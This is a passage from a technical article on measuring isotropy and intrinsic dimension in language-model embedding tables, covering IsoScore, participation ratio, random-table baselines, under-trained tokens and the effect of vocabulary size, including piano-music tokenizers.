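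This matters for embedding tables because their rows often have small norms. When all the dot products c · x are close to zero, every exponential is close to 1 and so is the score, whatever the shape of the cloud. That may be one reason Kulkarni and colleagues found that the partition score varied little across the output tables of their 108 small models and was largely unrelated to effective rank or mean cosine. Those two measures were correlated with each other, perhaps because a shared offset affects both.

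A rise in the partition score is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Chen and colleagues report a score of 0.53 for LLaMA3-8B with their training method, up from 0.41 for simple averages of the original model's hidden states. The vectors may have become more isotropic, but a smaller mean or shorter vectors could also have produced the increase.

### The six tests

Rudman and colleagues compared IsoScore with four other measures on artificial point clouds. Two were the cosine and partition scores. The third was a nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension divided by n, and the fourth was the share of variance in the first few principal components relative to their share in an isotropic cloud. They reported the cosine measure as 1 minus the absolute value of the mean cosine, so that 1 would indicate isotropy.

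| Test and expected result | IsoScore | Mean cosine | Partition score | Nearest-neighbour dimension | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift a round cloud: no change | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Multiply the covariance by a constant: no change | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Increase the variance in one direction: score falls towards 0 | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
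| Rotate the cloud: no change | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Fill more directions equally: score rises in proportion | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Add a ball of points to a line: score rises steadily from 0 to 1 | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The paper's prose contradicts this table on two entries, variance explained in the second test and the cosine in the fourth. The table is right on both, because multiplying all variances by the same number doesn't change their shares of the total, and rotating a cloud of points about the origin doesn't change the angles between them.

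The partition score's failure in the rotation test looks like an error in the experiment. Rotating a cloud rotates its eigenvectors too, so every dot product c · x stays the same. The test used a centred two-dimensional Gaussian with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, for which the formula above gives 0.45. The original cloud scored 0.445, but the two rotated copies scored 0.673 and 0.669. The formula gives 0.67 for perpendicular directions 30 degrees away from the eigenvectors, where the variances are 1.4 and 0.6, so the program probably used the wrong directions for the rotated clouds.

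IsoScore's result on the sixth test depends on the data having only three dimensions. Rudman and colleagues expect a good measure to score exactly 0.5 when the ball and the line contribute equal numbers of points. If the ball and the line also have the same centre and total variance, IsoScore equals 3/(n + 3) in n dimensions. This is 0.5 in three dimensions, but 0.23 in ten and 0.004 in 768, so IsoScore would fail the test at the width of a real model.

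The other criteria follow from the covariance definition of isotropy that Rudman and colleagues adopt. Any measure that depends on the mean fails the first test, and any measure computed from ratios of eigenvalues passes the first, second and fourth. The results show that IsoScore measures isotropy under this definition, but not that this is the property that matters for a given use of the vectors. They also don't show that IsoScore is better than other covariance measures, because the comparison left out the participation ratio, which would have done equally well after the same rescaling.

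### What the cosine still captures

A shared direction matters when vectors are compared by cosine, as in many search systems. When the mean cosine is 0.9, even unrelated items look similar, and the useful differences between pairs fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale. IsoScore does not detect this if the vectors are spread equally in every direction around their mean.

Adding the same vector a to every row of an output table adds h · a to every token's score, and the softmax function cancels any amount added equally to all scores. The mean cosine of the output table can therefore rise a great deal without changing any predictions. In an input table, the same shift would change the first layer's input.

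Training experiments confirm that mean cosine and IsoScore can change separately. Meyer and Buys continued training nine open models on ten African languages, in some runs adding a penalty on the mean cosine of the last layer's hidden states. With this penalty, the mean cosine ended 0.18 to 0.69 below the original models' value, while IsoScore changed by at most 0.011. A penalty on low isotropy raised IsoScore by 0.001 to 0.029 and had little effect on the mean cosine beyond that of ordinary training. IsoScores for hidden states are often close to zero, so these small changes may be large relative to the original scores.

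Meyer and Buys describe the cosine as a "local" measure and IsoScore as a "global" one. The label "local" is misleading, because they draw pairs of points at random from the whole cloud rather than only from close neighbours.

### IsoScore* for small samples and training

IsoScore comes out too low when there are few points relative to the number of dimensions. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) showed this in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* with a 768-dimensional Gaussian cloud whose variances were 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four directions and 1 in the rest. The true score was 0.86, but samples of not much more than 768 points scored well below that.

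For N independent Gaussian points, the size of the error follows from an approximate rule:

1/PR of the sample ≈ 1/PR of the whole cloud + 1/N.

With 700 points, the rule predicts a score of about 0.44 for this cloud, roughly half the true value. The error is much smaller when the true dimension is low. A cloud with a true participation ratio of 50 would have a measured ratio of about 47. Rudman and Eickhoff warn that the problem will affect nearly all previous work on isotropy, but that seems too strong for hidden states, whose participation ratios are often far below the sample size.

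Their remedy, IsoScore*, combines the covariance matrix of the small sample, C, with a reference matrix C₀ from a much larger one:

C* = (1 − ζ)C + ζC₀.

The rest of the calculation is unchanged, and ζ = 0 gives the original IsoScore. (One passage in the paper swaps the two weights, but the algorithm uses this version.) The method multiplies the sampling error by (1 − ζ)². With a ζ of 0.8 and a reference sample of 75,000 points, the 700 points should score about 0.83. But the score then mostly describes the reference sample, so it is a poor test of whether one small batch differs from the rest. Describing a complete embedding table needs no such correction, because its rows are the whole vocabulary rather than a sample.

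The main purpose of IsoScore* is to let developers control isotropy during training. Rudman and Eickhoff add a term to the ordinary training loss L:

L + λ(1 − IsoScore*).

The developer chooses the weight λ. A positive λ pushes the hidden states towards isotropy, and a negative one pushes them away. The fine-tuning experiments used hidden states pooled from all layers and a reference matrix recomputed after every pass through the training data. Leaving out the reference matrix lowered task performance by up to about 6%.

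Rudman and Eickhoff also give differentiability as a reason for the new version, since training needs a gradient. But the participation ratio is a smooth function of the covariance matrix's entries, so this objection seems to apply to the original procedure rather than the score itself. Summing squared matrix entries takes far less work than finding eigenvalues, so it might also make the penalty faster to compute. Meyer and Buys applied the penalty only to the last layer, partly because computing IsoScore* for every layer at each step was too slow.

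### Different formulas under one name

Some papers use the name IsoScore for a different calculation. In an appendix, Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as 1 minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, divided by log n. This divergence measures how far a set of shares p_k is from being equal. When the shares are those of the eigenvalues, the formula simplifies to their entropy divided by its largest possible value:

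−Σ p_k log p_k / log n.

Both formulas give 1 for a perfectly isotropic cloud and 0 for a line, but they differ widely in between. Eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1 score 0.79 by the entropy formula and 0.46 by the original. For the invented 768-dimensional table with 68 strong and 700 weak directions, the scores are 0.71 and 0.11. The logarithm in the entropy formula compresses the upper part of the scale, so a cloud that uses half of 768 dimensions evenly gets 0.90.

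*Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning* (2026) avoids the confusion by calling the entropy version IsoEntropy and the original IsoScore. It prefers IsoEntropy because small sampling fluctuations can drastically reduce IsoScore, even for a perfectly isotropic Gaussian. This happens when the sample has about as many points as dimensions, but with ten times as many points as dimensions, its IsoScore is still about 0.91.

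## Why can a barely trained table look high-dimensional?

A barely trained embedding table looks high-dimensional because its rows are still close to their random starting values, and random rows spread almost evenly in all directions. Training has to overwrite this randomness before a measure can show the structure the model has learned. Training overwrites it quickly for common tokens, slowly for rare ones, and sometimes not at all.

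### What a random table scores

The participation ratio of a random table follows from the angles between its rows. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix add up to the average squared length of the centred rows, and their squares add up to the average squared dot product between those rows. If these centred rows all have the same length, 1/PR is therefore the average squared cosine over all V² pairs, including each row paired with itself.

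Two independent Gaussian rows point in unrelated directions, and their squared cosine averages 1/d. A row paired with itself has a squared cosine of 1, and such pairs make up 1/V of the total. This gives

1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/V, or PR ≈ dV / (V + d).

Gaussian rows differ slightly in length, but with 512 columns the typical difference is only about 3%.

The table below shows the formula's results for random tables with 512 columns. The four vocabulary sizes are the ones Fradet and colleagues, who warn about this effect, used for piano music. The last column gives the range of the non-zero eigenvalues when each column of the random table has variance 1. This range comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Hadfield also uses. Under that law, the eigenvalues of a large random table lie between (1 − √(d/V))² and (1 + √(d/V))².

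| Tokens (V) | Participation ratio | IsoScore | Non-zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 115 | 0.22 | 0.73 to 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 339 | 0.66 | 0.08 to 2.9 |
| 5,000 | 464 | 0.91 | 0.46 to 1.7 |
| 20,000 | 499 | 0.975 | 0.71 to 1.3 |

Before any training, a random embedding table appears to use its space almost perfectly when judged by participation ratio, IsoScore, mean cosine or partition score. A random table of GPT-2's size, with 50,257 rows and 768 columns, has a participation ratio of about 756 and an IsoScore of 0.985. The mean cosine of a large random table is practically 0, and its partition score is above 0.999 with the usual initial standard deviation of 0.02.

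Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general rule for brain recordings and network activations:

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ,

where P and Q are the numbers of rows and columns, and γ is the dimension that an unlimited number of both would reveal. Independent random numbers have no finite γ, so the last term disappears and the formula for a random table remains. Chun and colleagues also offer a corrected estimator of γ, which leaves out the terms where a row or column meets itself. It would be a poor way to score a random table, because its denominator then averages zero and the result could be almost anything.

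The random score also depends on how much weight each token gets. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) prove that the stable rank of the vectors entering a newly initialised transformer stays below a constant that depends on the token frequencies but not on the model's width, because common tokens repeat the same few rows in the data.

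Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank. If all rows of a random 768-column table are weighted equally, the participation ratio is about 756. Weighting each row by its token's frequency lowers the ratio to about 78 and gives a stable rank of about 11. A trained table with a frequency-weighted dimension of 78 might therefore have the same spread as it had at initialization.

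### Mixing trained and untrained rows

Real tables contain both trained and untrained rows. Suppose the trained rows of a very large 512-column table spread evenly over only 50 directions, while the untrained rows spread over all 512. Suppose also that all rows have the same length and both groups are centred on the origin.

The squared cosine averages 1/50 for two trained rows and 1/512 for any pair that includes an untrained one. If a fraction u of the rows is untrained, the chance of drawing two trained rows is (1 − u)², so

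1/PR = (1 − u)²/50 + (1 − (1 − u)²)/512.

| Untrained rows | Participation ratio | Above 5% of the largest eigenvalue | 90% of variance | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 1% | 51 | 50 | 46 | 140 |
| 10% | 60 | 50 | 50 | 297 |
| 30% | 93 | 50 | 342 | 405 |
| 50% | 155 | 512 | 410 | 456 |
| 90% | 469 | 512 | 456 | 508 |
| 100% | 512 | 512 | 461 | 512 |

The number of directions counted under the 5% threshold stays at 50 until untrained rows make up about 35% of the table. The variance in each of the other 462 directions then passes the threshold at the same time, and the count jumps to 512. The participation ratio instead rises smoothly, and is still only 93 when 30% of the rows are untrained.

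Effective rank is by far the most sensitive measure. It nearly triples when 1% of the rows are untrained, because taking square roots of the variances enlarges the 462 small ones relative to the large ones. A share of 1% is realistic, since Land and Bartolo (2024) found severely under-trained tokens in every model they tested in *Fishing for Magikarp*, typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The example exaggerates the jump, though, because the trained rows of a real table would already have some variance outside their main directions.

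The formula also works when the randomness lies inside every row instead of in separate rows, with u as the random share of the table's total variance. Lopardo and colleagues compared the embedding tables of the untied OLMo-1B after 20,000 training steps with their initial values. The mean cosine between a row and its initial version was 0.87 in the input table and 0.56 in the output table. A cosine of 0.87 means that about three quarters of a row's squared length still lies along its starting direction. If the remaining quarter were spread over 50 dimensions of a 512-dimensional table, the participation ratio would be about 330, even though everything the model had learned would lie in those 50 dimensions.

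### Why row length matters

The assumption of equal lengths often fails. When lengths differ, u is the untrained rows' share of the total squared length, not their share of the rows. If half of the rows are untrained but only half as long as the others, u is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the participation ratio is 74 instead of 155.

Weight decay can remove the effect by shrinking the unseen rows of an untied input table to almost nothing. The rows shrink more at higher learning rates. Liu and colleagues calculate that, over a million steps, they reach a length of around 10⁻¹² at a peak rate of 0.0004 and around 10⁻³⁵ at 0.0012. Rows this short add nothing to the spread, but they can still badly distort estimates based on nearest neighbours.

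In other models, the rows of unseen tokens keep their initial length. OLMo 2's developers exempted its embeddings from weight decay. According to Land and Bartolo, Pythia's training code decays only the weights used in the current computation, so the row of a token that never occurs stays at its small initial length. Two models with the same number of unseen tokens can therefore get very different amounts of false dimension from them.

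Rows that do get updates can also remain noisy. Nakatsuka and Kubo simulated a single coordinate trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, on gradients of pure noise that averaged zero. When the coordinate got a gradient at every step, its typical distance from zero grew with the square root of the number of steps. When it got one in only 1% of steps, it still moved about half as far. So a rare token's row can lose its initial values without learning anything, because new noise replaces the old.

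### Do real rows keep their starting values?

Two studies of Pythia seem to disagree about how much of the embedding table still reflects its random initialization. In Pythia-12B, Papadimitriou and Prince found that only the hundred most common words lost all correlation with their random starting arrangement, and OLMo-7B showed the same pattern. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) found that the shortest tenth of the rows in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M had a cosine of only 0.02 with their own starting values and had moved as far as the other rows.

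The studies measured different things. Quemy measured the cosine between each row and its starting values. Papadimitriou and Prince measured the distances between all pairs of words in a frequency group, at the start and end of training, and checked whether the pairs that were initially far apart were still far apart. If training adds the same vector to every row, the cosine with the starting values falls, but the differences between rows stay the same. Comparing distances can therefore detect traces of the initial values that the cosine misses.

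Without such a shared movement, however, comparing arrangements is the less sensitive of the two. If every row keeps a cosine of c with its initial values and the rest is unrelated noise, the correlation between the old and new pairwise similarities is only c². A cosine of 0.02 would give a correlation of 0.0004, which is too small to see in a plot. So if the rare words in Pythia-12B moved independently of each other, they must have kept much more of their starting values than the short rows in the small models did.

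That could easily be the case, because the models differ greatly in size, and smaller models usually train with higher learning rates, which move their rows further from their initial values. The two groups of rows also differ. Papadimitriou and Prince chose complete words from the thousand most frequent, while Quemy chose rows by length, which is only loosely related to frequency. Across Pythia-410M's table, the rank correlation between a row's length and its token's count in a Wikipedia corpus was 0.44. Running both measurements on both sets of models would settle the question, and the checkpoints are public.

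Neither result shows how much of a finished table is noise. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) tried to find out by examining the eigenvalues of GPT-2's centred table. Most formed a continuous bulk that matched a prediction from random matrix theory, and a few lay above it. The paper interprets the bulk as noise and the outliers as signal.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction was for noise with unequal variances, and the paper estimated those variances from GPT-2's own table. When a table has 65 times as many rows as columns, the eigenvalues predicted by random matrix theory are very close to the ones used as input, so learned structure would have matched about as well. A better test is to compare GPT-2's table with a plain random one, whose entries are independent and have equal variance. At GPT-2's size, the random table's eigenvalues would all lie between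 0.77 and 1.26 times their average, so any wider spread must come from something other than this kind of noise.

### When unused rows end up together

Training can instead push unused rows into nearly the same place. This happens in output tables and tied tables, where every row gets a gradient at every step. For a token that is never the correct answer, that gradient is a sum of hidden states, each weighted by the probability the model gives the token. Each update moves the row in the opposite direction, which lowers the token's score. Unused tokens all have similar, very small probabilities, so their rows get nearly the same update.

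BERT's 994 unused placeholder tokens have nearly identical rows, seemingly as a result of this process. A row of 768 random entries with a standard deviation of 0.02 starts out about 0.55 long, but after training, the part that differs from row to row is only 0.125 long. The differences between the rows must therefore also have shrunk, presumably through weight decay.

What remains of those differences still resembles the initial noise. Their dimension by Hadfield's measure is 561, close to the roughly 609 expected of a purely random table with 994 rows and 768 columns. This evidence is only circumstantial, because it comes from the finished model and not from a record of how the rows moved during training.

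Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 shows a similar pattern. Its vocabulary includes 99 tokens that were deliberately left unused. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compared their rows with those of 100 randomly chosen used tokens and found that the unused rows were more similar to each other in all four model sizes, most clearly in the narrowest. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on a symbolic reasoning task. It needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy when the symbols were unused tokens, but only about 500 when they were adjectives and letters. The researchers suggest that the similarity between the unused rows may explain the slower learning.

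Unused rows of this kind lower the measured dimension. In the 512-column example, suppose half of the rows are identical and orthogonal to the 50 trained directions. A third of the variance then lies along the line joining the mean of the trained rows to the identical rows. The participation ratio falls from 50 to about 8, whereas scattered unused rows raised it to 155. The mean cosine rises from 0 to 0.25.

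Smaller groups have less influence. If 10% of the rows are identical, the participation ratio is 40, and at BERT's share of 3% it barely changes. So we can't predict the error, or even its direction, from the number of unused tokens unless we also know whether their rows are scattered or close together.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Researchers first became interested in under-trained tokens because they can make a model behave strangely. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Such "glitch tokens" arise when a developer builds the tokenizer from one collection of text and trains the model on another, so some tokens almost never occur in training.

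Land and Bartolo's method has three steps. The first checks the tokenizer to set aside tokens it can never produce from text and fragments of characters that can't stand alone. The second ranks the remaining tokens by a property of their rows. In untied models, this property is the length of the input row, because the rows of unseen tokens either shrink under weight decay or keep their short initial length. In tied models, it is the cosine distance to the average row of tokens known to be unused, which relies on unused rows pointing in a shared direction.

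The last step tests the 2% of tokens that look least trained. Land and Bartolo give the model repetitive prompts that would lead it to output almost any normal token. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. The rankings closely followed how often each token occurred in training. When they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens with prompts, 191 failed, compared with 175 when they tested only the top 2% of the ranking. But a failed prompt doesn't always mean that a token is poorly trained. A token that marks the beginning of a text, for example, appears in every input but never as an answer, so the model may fail to output it even though its input row is well trained.

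Their results also show more candidates failing when the tokenizer doesn't match the training data. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 200 of its 999 candidates failed, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2. Pythia's tokenizer was built from the model's own training data, and only 14 of 993 candidates failed in the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

In a tied table, a row's length is a poor guide to whether its token is under-trained. Quemy found that GPT-2's shortest rows tend to belong to common tokens, and that only 50 of 97 confirmed under-trained tokens were in the shortest tenth. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) likewise found that many of GPT-2's longest output rows belong to rare tokens. Many of the model's 141 known glitch tokens never occur in a nine-billion-token sample of web text similar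 to its training data.

Later methods differ in how they find candidate tokens and how they test them. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on multilingual tokenizers, added dummy tokens that never occurred in training and then looked for real tokens with similar rows. The dummy tokens are certain to be untrained, but they must be added before training starts. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters of rows, while GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. *GlitchPatch* (2026) tests a token by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters.

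All of these methods are designed to detect extreme cases. A token that occurred a few hundred times may pass every test and still have a row that is mostly noise. Such tokens could affect a table's dimension more than the extreme cases do, because there are probably many more of them.

### Comparing a table with its random baseline

The best comparison is the model's own initial checkpoint, saved before the first training step. It contains the actual starting values, so the comparison requires no assumptions about how the developers sampled them, and it also shows how far each row has moved. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI have published such checkpoints for Pythia and OLMo, but most developers release only the finished model.

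Anyone can instead generate a random table with the same number of rows and columns as the real data, then apply the same token weighting and preprocessing. If the analyst samples 512 tokens from the real table, the random table should also have 512 rows.

Nearly all of the apparent growth in dimension in Hadfield's results for BERT comes from the sample size. By his measure, the dimension of random rows would rise from about 12% of the width at 100 tokens to 98% at 10,000, while BERT's rises from 11% to 85%. At 512 tokens, random rows would score about 421, compared with BERT's 380. At all three sample sizes, the dimension of BERT's table is between 87% and 90% of the random value.

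A third check is to remove the rows of unseen tokens and measure again. Removing the same number of random rows from a second copy of the table shows how much of the change comes simply from having fewer rows. Some rows of unseen tokens are easy to identify. Quemy found that the table of GLM-4.7, a large open model from Z.ai, has 187 rows beyond the end of its tokenizer's vocabulary and 128 rows that are exactly zero.

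Finding the other unseen tokens requires counts from the training data itself. Quemy counted tokens in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that contains only 68% of Pythia's vocabulary and 25% of the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B. Most of the missing tokens surely occurred in the models' far larger training data, so removing all of them would also discard many trained rows. When full counts are available, as they are for OLMo, an analyst can raise the minimum count step by step and see whether the dimension levels off.

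## How does vocabulary size change the measurements?

Adding tokens to a vocabulary usually raises the dimension estimated by PCA and often lowers the dimension estimated from nearest neighbours. Either change can occur even if the model has learned nothing new about its tokens. While the vocabulary size V is smaller than the embedding width d, each added row raises the maximum dimension PCA can find. Most added rows also belong to rare tokens, whose embeddings may remain close to noise after training. The most direct evidence comes from models of piano music, whose vocabularies are sometimes smaller than d.

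### Turning notes into tokens

A music tokenizer usually uses several tokens for each note. In the TSD format, each note has one token for pitch, one for velocity (how hard the player strikes the key) and one for duration, while separate tokens move time forward. Fradet and colleagues note that such vocabularies often have only 200 to 500 tokens, although the models' embeddings have 512 to 1,024 dimensions. They consider this a poor use of the embedding space and try to improve it with byte pair encoding, which most language models use for text.

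Byte pair encoding (BPE) starts from a set of basic tokens and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in the data. It adds a token for that pair, replaces the pair with it everywhere, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In music, one merge might join the pitch D3 to a velocity of 60, and a later merge might add the duration, so that one token stands for the whole note. Tokens from further merges can cover several notes in a row. Going from 149 tokens to 20,000 takes 19,851 merges.

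Fradet and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with 512-dimensional embeddings. They compared the 149 basic tokens with BPE vocabularies of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000, and repeated the comparison in REMI, a format that marks bars and beats. The number of layers and the width stayed the same, but BPE shortens the sequences as well as enlarging the vocabulary, so a fixed number of input tokens covers more music.

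### More dimensions, but a smaller share

In the causal models on TSD, increasing the vocabulary from 149 to 20,000 tokens raised the PCA dimension from 62 to 146 and the reported IsoScore from 0.899 to 0.976. Fradet and colleagues conclude that BPE makes the embeddings fill more of the space and spread more evenly.

The table below compares these results with the limits imposed by the number of rows and columns. Where a figure depends on a PCA threshold, the threshold is assumed to be scikit-dimension's default of 5% of the largest eigenvalue.

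| | 149 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reported PCA dimension | 62 | 146 |
| Highest possible PCA dimension | 148 | 512 |
| Share of the possible dimensions | 42% | 29% |
| Reported IsoScore | 0.899 | 0.976 |
| IsoScore of a random table | 0.22 | 0.975 |
| Highest IsoScore for this number of tokens | 0.29 | 1 |
| Highest IsoScore that fits the PCA dimension | 0.16 | 0.66 |

The number of dimensions more than doubled, but the share of possible dimensions fell by almost a third. Dividing by the PCA dimension of a random table instead of the maximum gives the same shares. At both sizes, even the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a random table is above the 5% threshold, so the table's PCA dimension equals the maximum.

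A developer who wants to compress the table needs the absolute number, because it indicates how many columns a smaller version would require. Measuring how far training has moved the table from an even spread requires the share, which suggests that the larger table is more concentrated.

The low count for 149 tokens is also only weak evidence that the model wastes its width. The hidden states have 512 coordinates too, but they vary with the surrounding music as well as the token, so there can be far more than 149 distinct ones and the limit of 148 dimensions doesn't apply to them. A narrower embedding table followed by a linear map to 512 coordinates could reproduce the same 149 rows exactly, and the layers above could still use their full width.

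### IsoScores that do not fit

If Fradet and colleagues used Rudman and colleagues' IsoScore formula on the complete embedding tables, they could not have obtained the scores they report. For 149 tokens, the formula gives at most 0.29, but the reported score is 0.899.

The IsoScore of 0.976 for 20,000 tokens is possible in itself but doesn't fit the PCA dimension. It requires a participation ratio of about 500. If only 146 of the 512 eigenvalues exceed 5% of the largest, the participation ratio can be at most about 340, which gives an IsoScore of 0.66. This maximum occurs when one eigenvalue is 1, the next 145 are about 0.1 and the other 366 are 0.05. A threshold of 10% would allow an IsoScore of 0.88, which is still too low.

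Some simple explanations do not fit the scores. The program might have treated the 512 columns as points in a space with one dimension per token. That would allow a high score for 149 tokens but limit the score for 20,000 tokens to about 0.03. The entropy formula that some papers call IsoScore gives at most 0.80 for 149 tokens. Restricting the calculation to the 148 available dimensions would raise that maximum to 1, but a PCA dimension of 62 would then limit the score to 0.57.

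So it is still unclear how Fradet and colleagues computed the scores. The score of 0.976 is almost what a random table would get, but a random table of that size would have a PCA dimension of 512, not 146. On their companion site, they promised to release the trained models after the paper's acceptance, and anyone with the embedding tables could recompute both measures from the same eigenvalues. Until someone does, the PCA dimensions are the safer evidence, although they also depend on an unstated threshold.

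### FisherS and the number of pairs

Fradet and colleagues used another estimate, FisherS, alongside PCA. It relies on the fact that two random directions are less likely to be similar in a space with more dimensions.

The usual procedure first centres the points and discards principal components with less than a tenth of the largest variance. It scales the remaining components to variance 1 and each point to length 1. It then counts the pairs whose cosine exceeds some value α. For points spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, the expected fraction of such pairs is approximately

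p = (1 − α²)^((n − 1)/2) / (α√(2πn)).

The estimate is the n for which this formula gives the observed fraction. At α = 0.6, the expected fraction is about 3% in ten dimensions, 0.2% in twenty and 0.0002% in fifty.

A small vocabulary has too few pairs to measure such small fractions. With 149 tokens there are 11,026 pairs, so the smallest fraction above zero is about 0.009%, which corresponds to a limit of 33 dimensions. With 20,000 tokens the limit is about 75. A lower α would raise both limits, but the larger vocabulary's would still be higher. Two clouds with the same high dimension could therefore get different FisherS estimates because one has more points.

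FisherS also gives little information about isotropy because it scales every retained component to variance 1, which removes the differences in variance between them. The estimate could stay the same even if some of those components originally had nine times as much variance as others.

### A vocabulary with many unused tokens

PVDm, one of Fradet and colleagues' own vocabularies, is a test of their warning about untrained rows. Its 28,185 tokens include one for every combination of pitch, velocity and duration, and many of them never occur in the music.

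This may happen because the larger vocabulary seems to include every combination of pitch, velocity and duration. The two vocabulary sizes fit exactly if the basic vocabulary has 88 pitches (one for each piano key), 16 velocities, 20 durations and 25 other tokens. These add up to 149, while 88 × 16 × 20 + 25 is 28,185. A full set of combinations includes notes that pianists hardly ever play, such as the lowest key struck with full force for the shortest time. BPE avoids most of these because it only merges pairs that occur in the data, but it can still leave rarely used tokens when later merges absorb nearly all of a token's occurrences.

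The causal model's PVDm table has a PCA dimension of only 38, lower than the 62 for the basic vocabulary, even though the PVDm table has 189 times as many rows. If thousands of unused rows had kept random values of ordinary length, its PCA dimension should be very high.

One possible reason is that training pushed the unused rows together. GPT-2's design ties the input and output tables, and unused tokens in a tied table get nearly identical updates. In the earlier 512-column example, where the trained rows spread evenly over 50 directions, a group of identical unused rows adds one strong direction. Once the group makes up more than 40% of the table, this direction raises the 5% threshold above the variance of every other direction, and the PCA dimension drops from 51 to 1. Real eigenvalues are less uniform, so the drop would be more gradual, but 38 is consistent with this kind of effect.

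The low value could also reflect something the model learned. Suppose each combined token's row is the sum of a pitch vector, a velocity vector and a duration vector. After centring, the 28,160 combinations would span at most 87 + 15 + 19 = 121 dimensions, and fewer if neighbouring pitches or durations have similar vectors. A third possible explanation, if the tables were untied, is that weight decay shrank the unused rows until they contributed almost nothing.

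Measuring the table again without the unused rows would help separate these explanations. The unused tokens are easy to identify by tokenizing the training music and counting how often each token appears. The current result shows that a large number of unused tokens does not always inflate the PCA dimension.

### More tokens, fewer examples of each

The vocabulary with the highest measured dimension is not necessarily the best one for a task. When Fradet and colleagues increased the vocabulary on TSD from 10,000 tokens to 20,000, the measured dimension rose but genre classification accuracy fell from 0.904 to 0.851. Doubling the vocabulary leaves fewer examples of the average token, which may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

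Similar measurements of embedding geometry are hard to find for text models with different vocabulary sizes. But several text experiments have measured how vocabulary size affects compression, training and accuracy, and their results help predict how it would affect the embedding tables.

*Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) covers the largest range of vocabulary sizes, from 32,768 to 2,097,152 tokens. It trained GPT-2 models in three sizes on 80 billion tokens of web text. In all three, prediction error per character, which allows a fair comparison between tokenizers, first fell and then rose as the vocabulary grew. The share of tokens that received more than 100 updates fell from 97.6% with the smallest vocabulary to 7.3% with the largest.

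The number of tokens with more than 100 updates still rose from about 32,000 to 153,000. But the largest table had 1.94 million rows with 100 or fewer updates. If those rows were all untrained, they would dominate any measure that gives each token equal weight. In the 512-column example with 50 trained directions, the same trained rows would give a participation ratio of about 488 if the untrained rows were scattered at random and about 4 if they were identical.

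Real rows would fall between these extremes, because even a few dozen updates can change a row considerably. If the models tied their input and output embedding tables, as GPT-2 normally does, every row would have received some updates.

Vocabularies of more ordinary size have a milder form of the same problem. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared tokenizers with 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, a range that includes many current models. The smallest vocabulary already had a single token for each of the 2,500 frequent words in the test. Enlarging it mainly added rare tokens and made token frequencies more uneven.

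Weighting rows by frequency reduces the influence of these rare tokens, but the baseline still depends on vocabulary size. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank and the embedding table is random with 768 columns, increasing the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 raises the frequency-weighted participation ratio from about 70 to 95. Without weighting, the ratio rises only from 744 to 765. Comparing weighted dimensions across vocabularies therefore requires a separate random baseline for each size.

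Enlarging the vocabulary can sharply reduce the number of training examples per token. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model with the Llama 3.2 architecture using vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The larger vocabularies reduced the average number of tokens per Arabic word from 1.37 to 1.10. The same text then contains about 20% fewer tokens, spread over four times as many embedding rows, so the average row gets only about a fifth as many examples. The better compression did not reliably improve accuracy on Arabic tests.

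With BPE, researchers could separate the effect of adding rows to the embedding matrix from the effect on existing rows. When BPE vocabularies are built from the same data, each larger one contains the smaller ones, because the algorithm makes the same merges in the same order. Researchers could measure only the rows of the shared tokens in every model, which would keep the number of rows fixed. Any change in the intrinsic dimension of those rows would have to come from training, although the shared tokens would also become less frequent as new merges absorbed some of their occurrences.

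### Why extra rows can lower a nearest-neighbour estimate

Nearest-neighbour estimates often change in the opposite direction to PCA estimates. Quemy showed this by randomly sampling rows from finished embedding tables and applying TwoNN, which uses each row's two closest neighbours.

If r₁ and r₂ are the distances from a row to its closest and second-closest neighbours, the estimate for N rows is

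dimension = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁).

The estimated dimension is the inverse of the average logarithm of the ratio of each token's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. If the second neighbour is typically 7% farther away than the first, the estimate is about 14, and if it is only 0.6% farther, the estimate is about 160. In a high-dimensional cloud, a small increase in radius takes in many more points, so the first two neighbours tend to be at nearly equal distances.

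The table shows the median of five random samples at each size. K3 is a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Rows in the sample | Pythia-160M | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | K3 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 161 | 334 | 47 | 339 |
| 4,000 | 78 | 148 | 172 | 393 |
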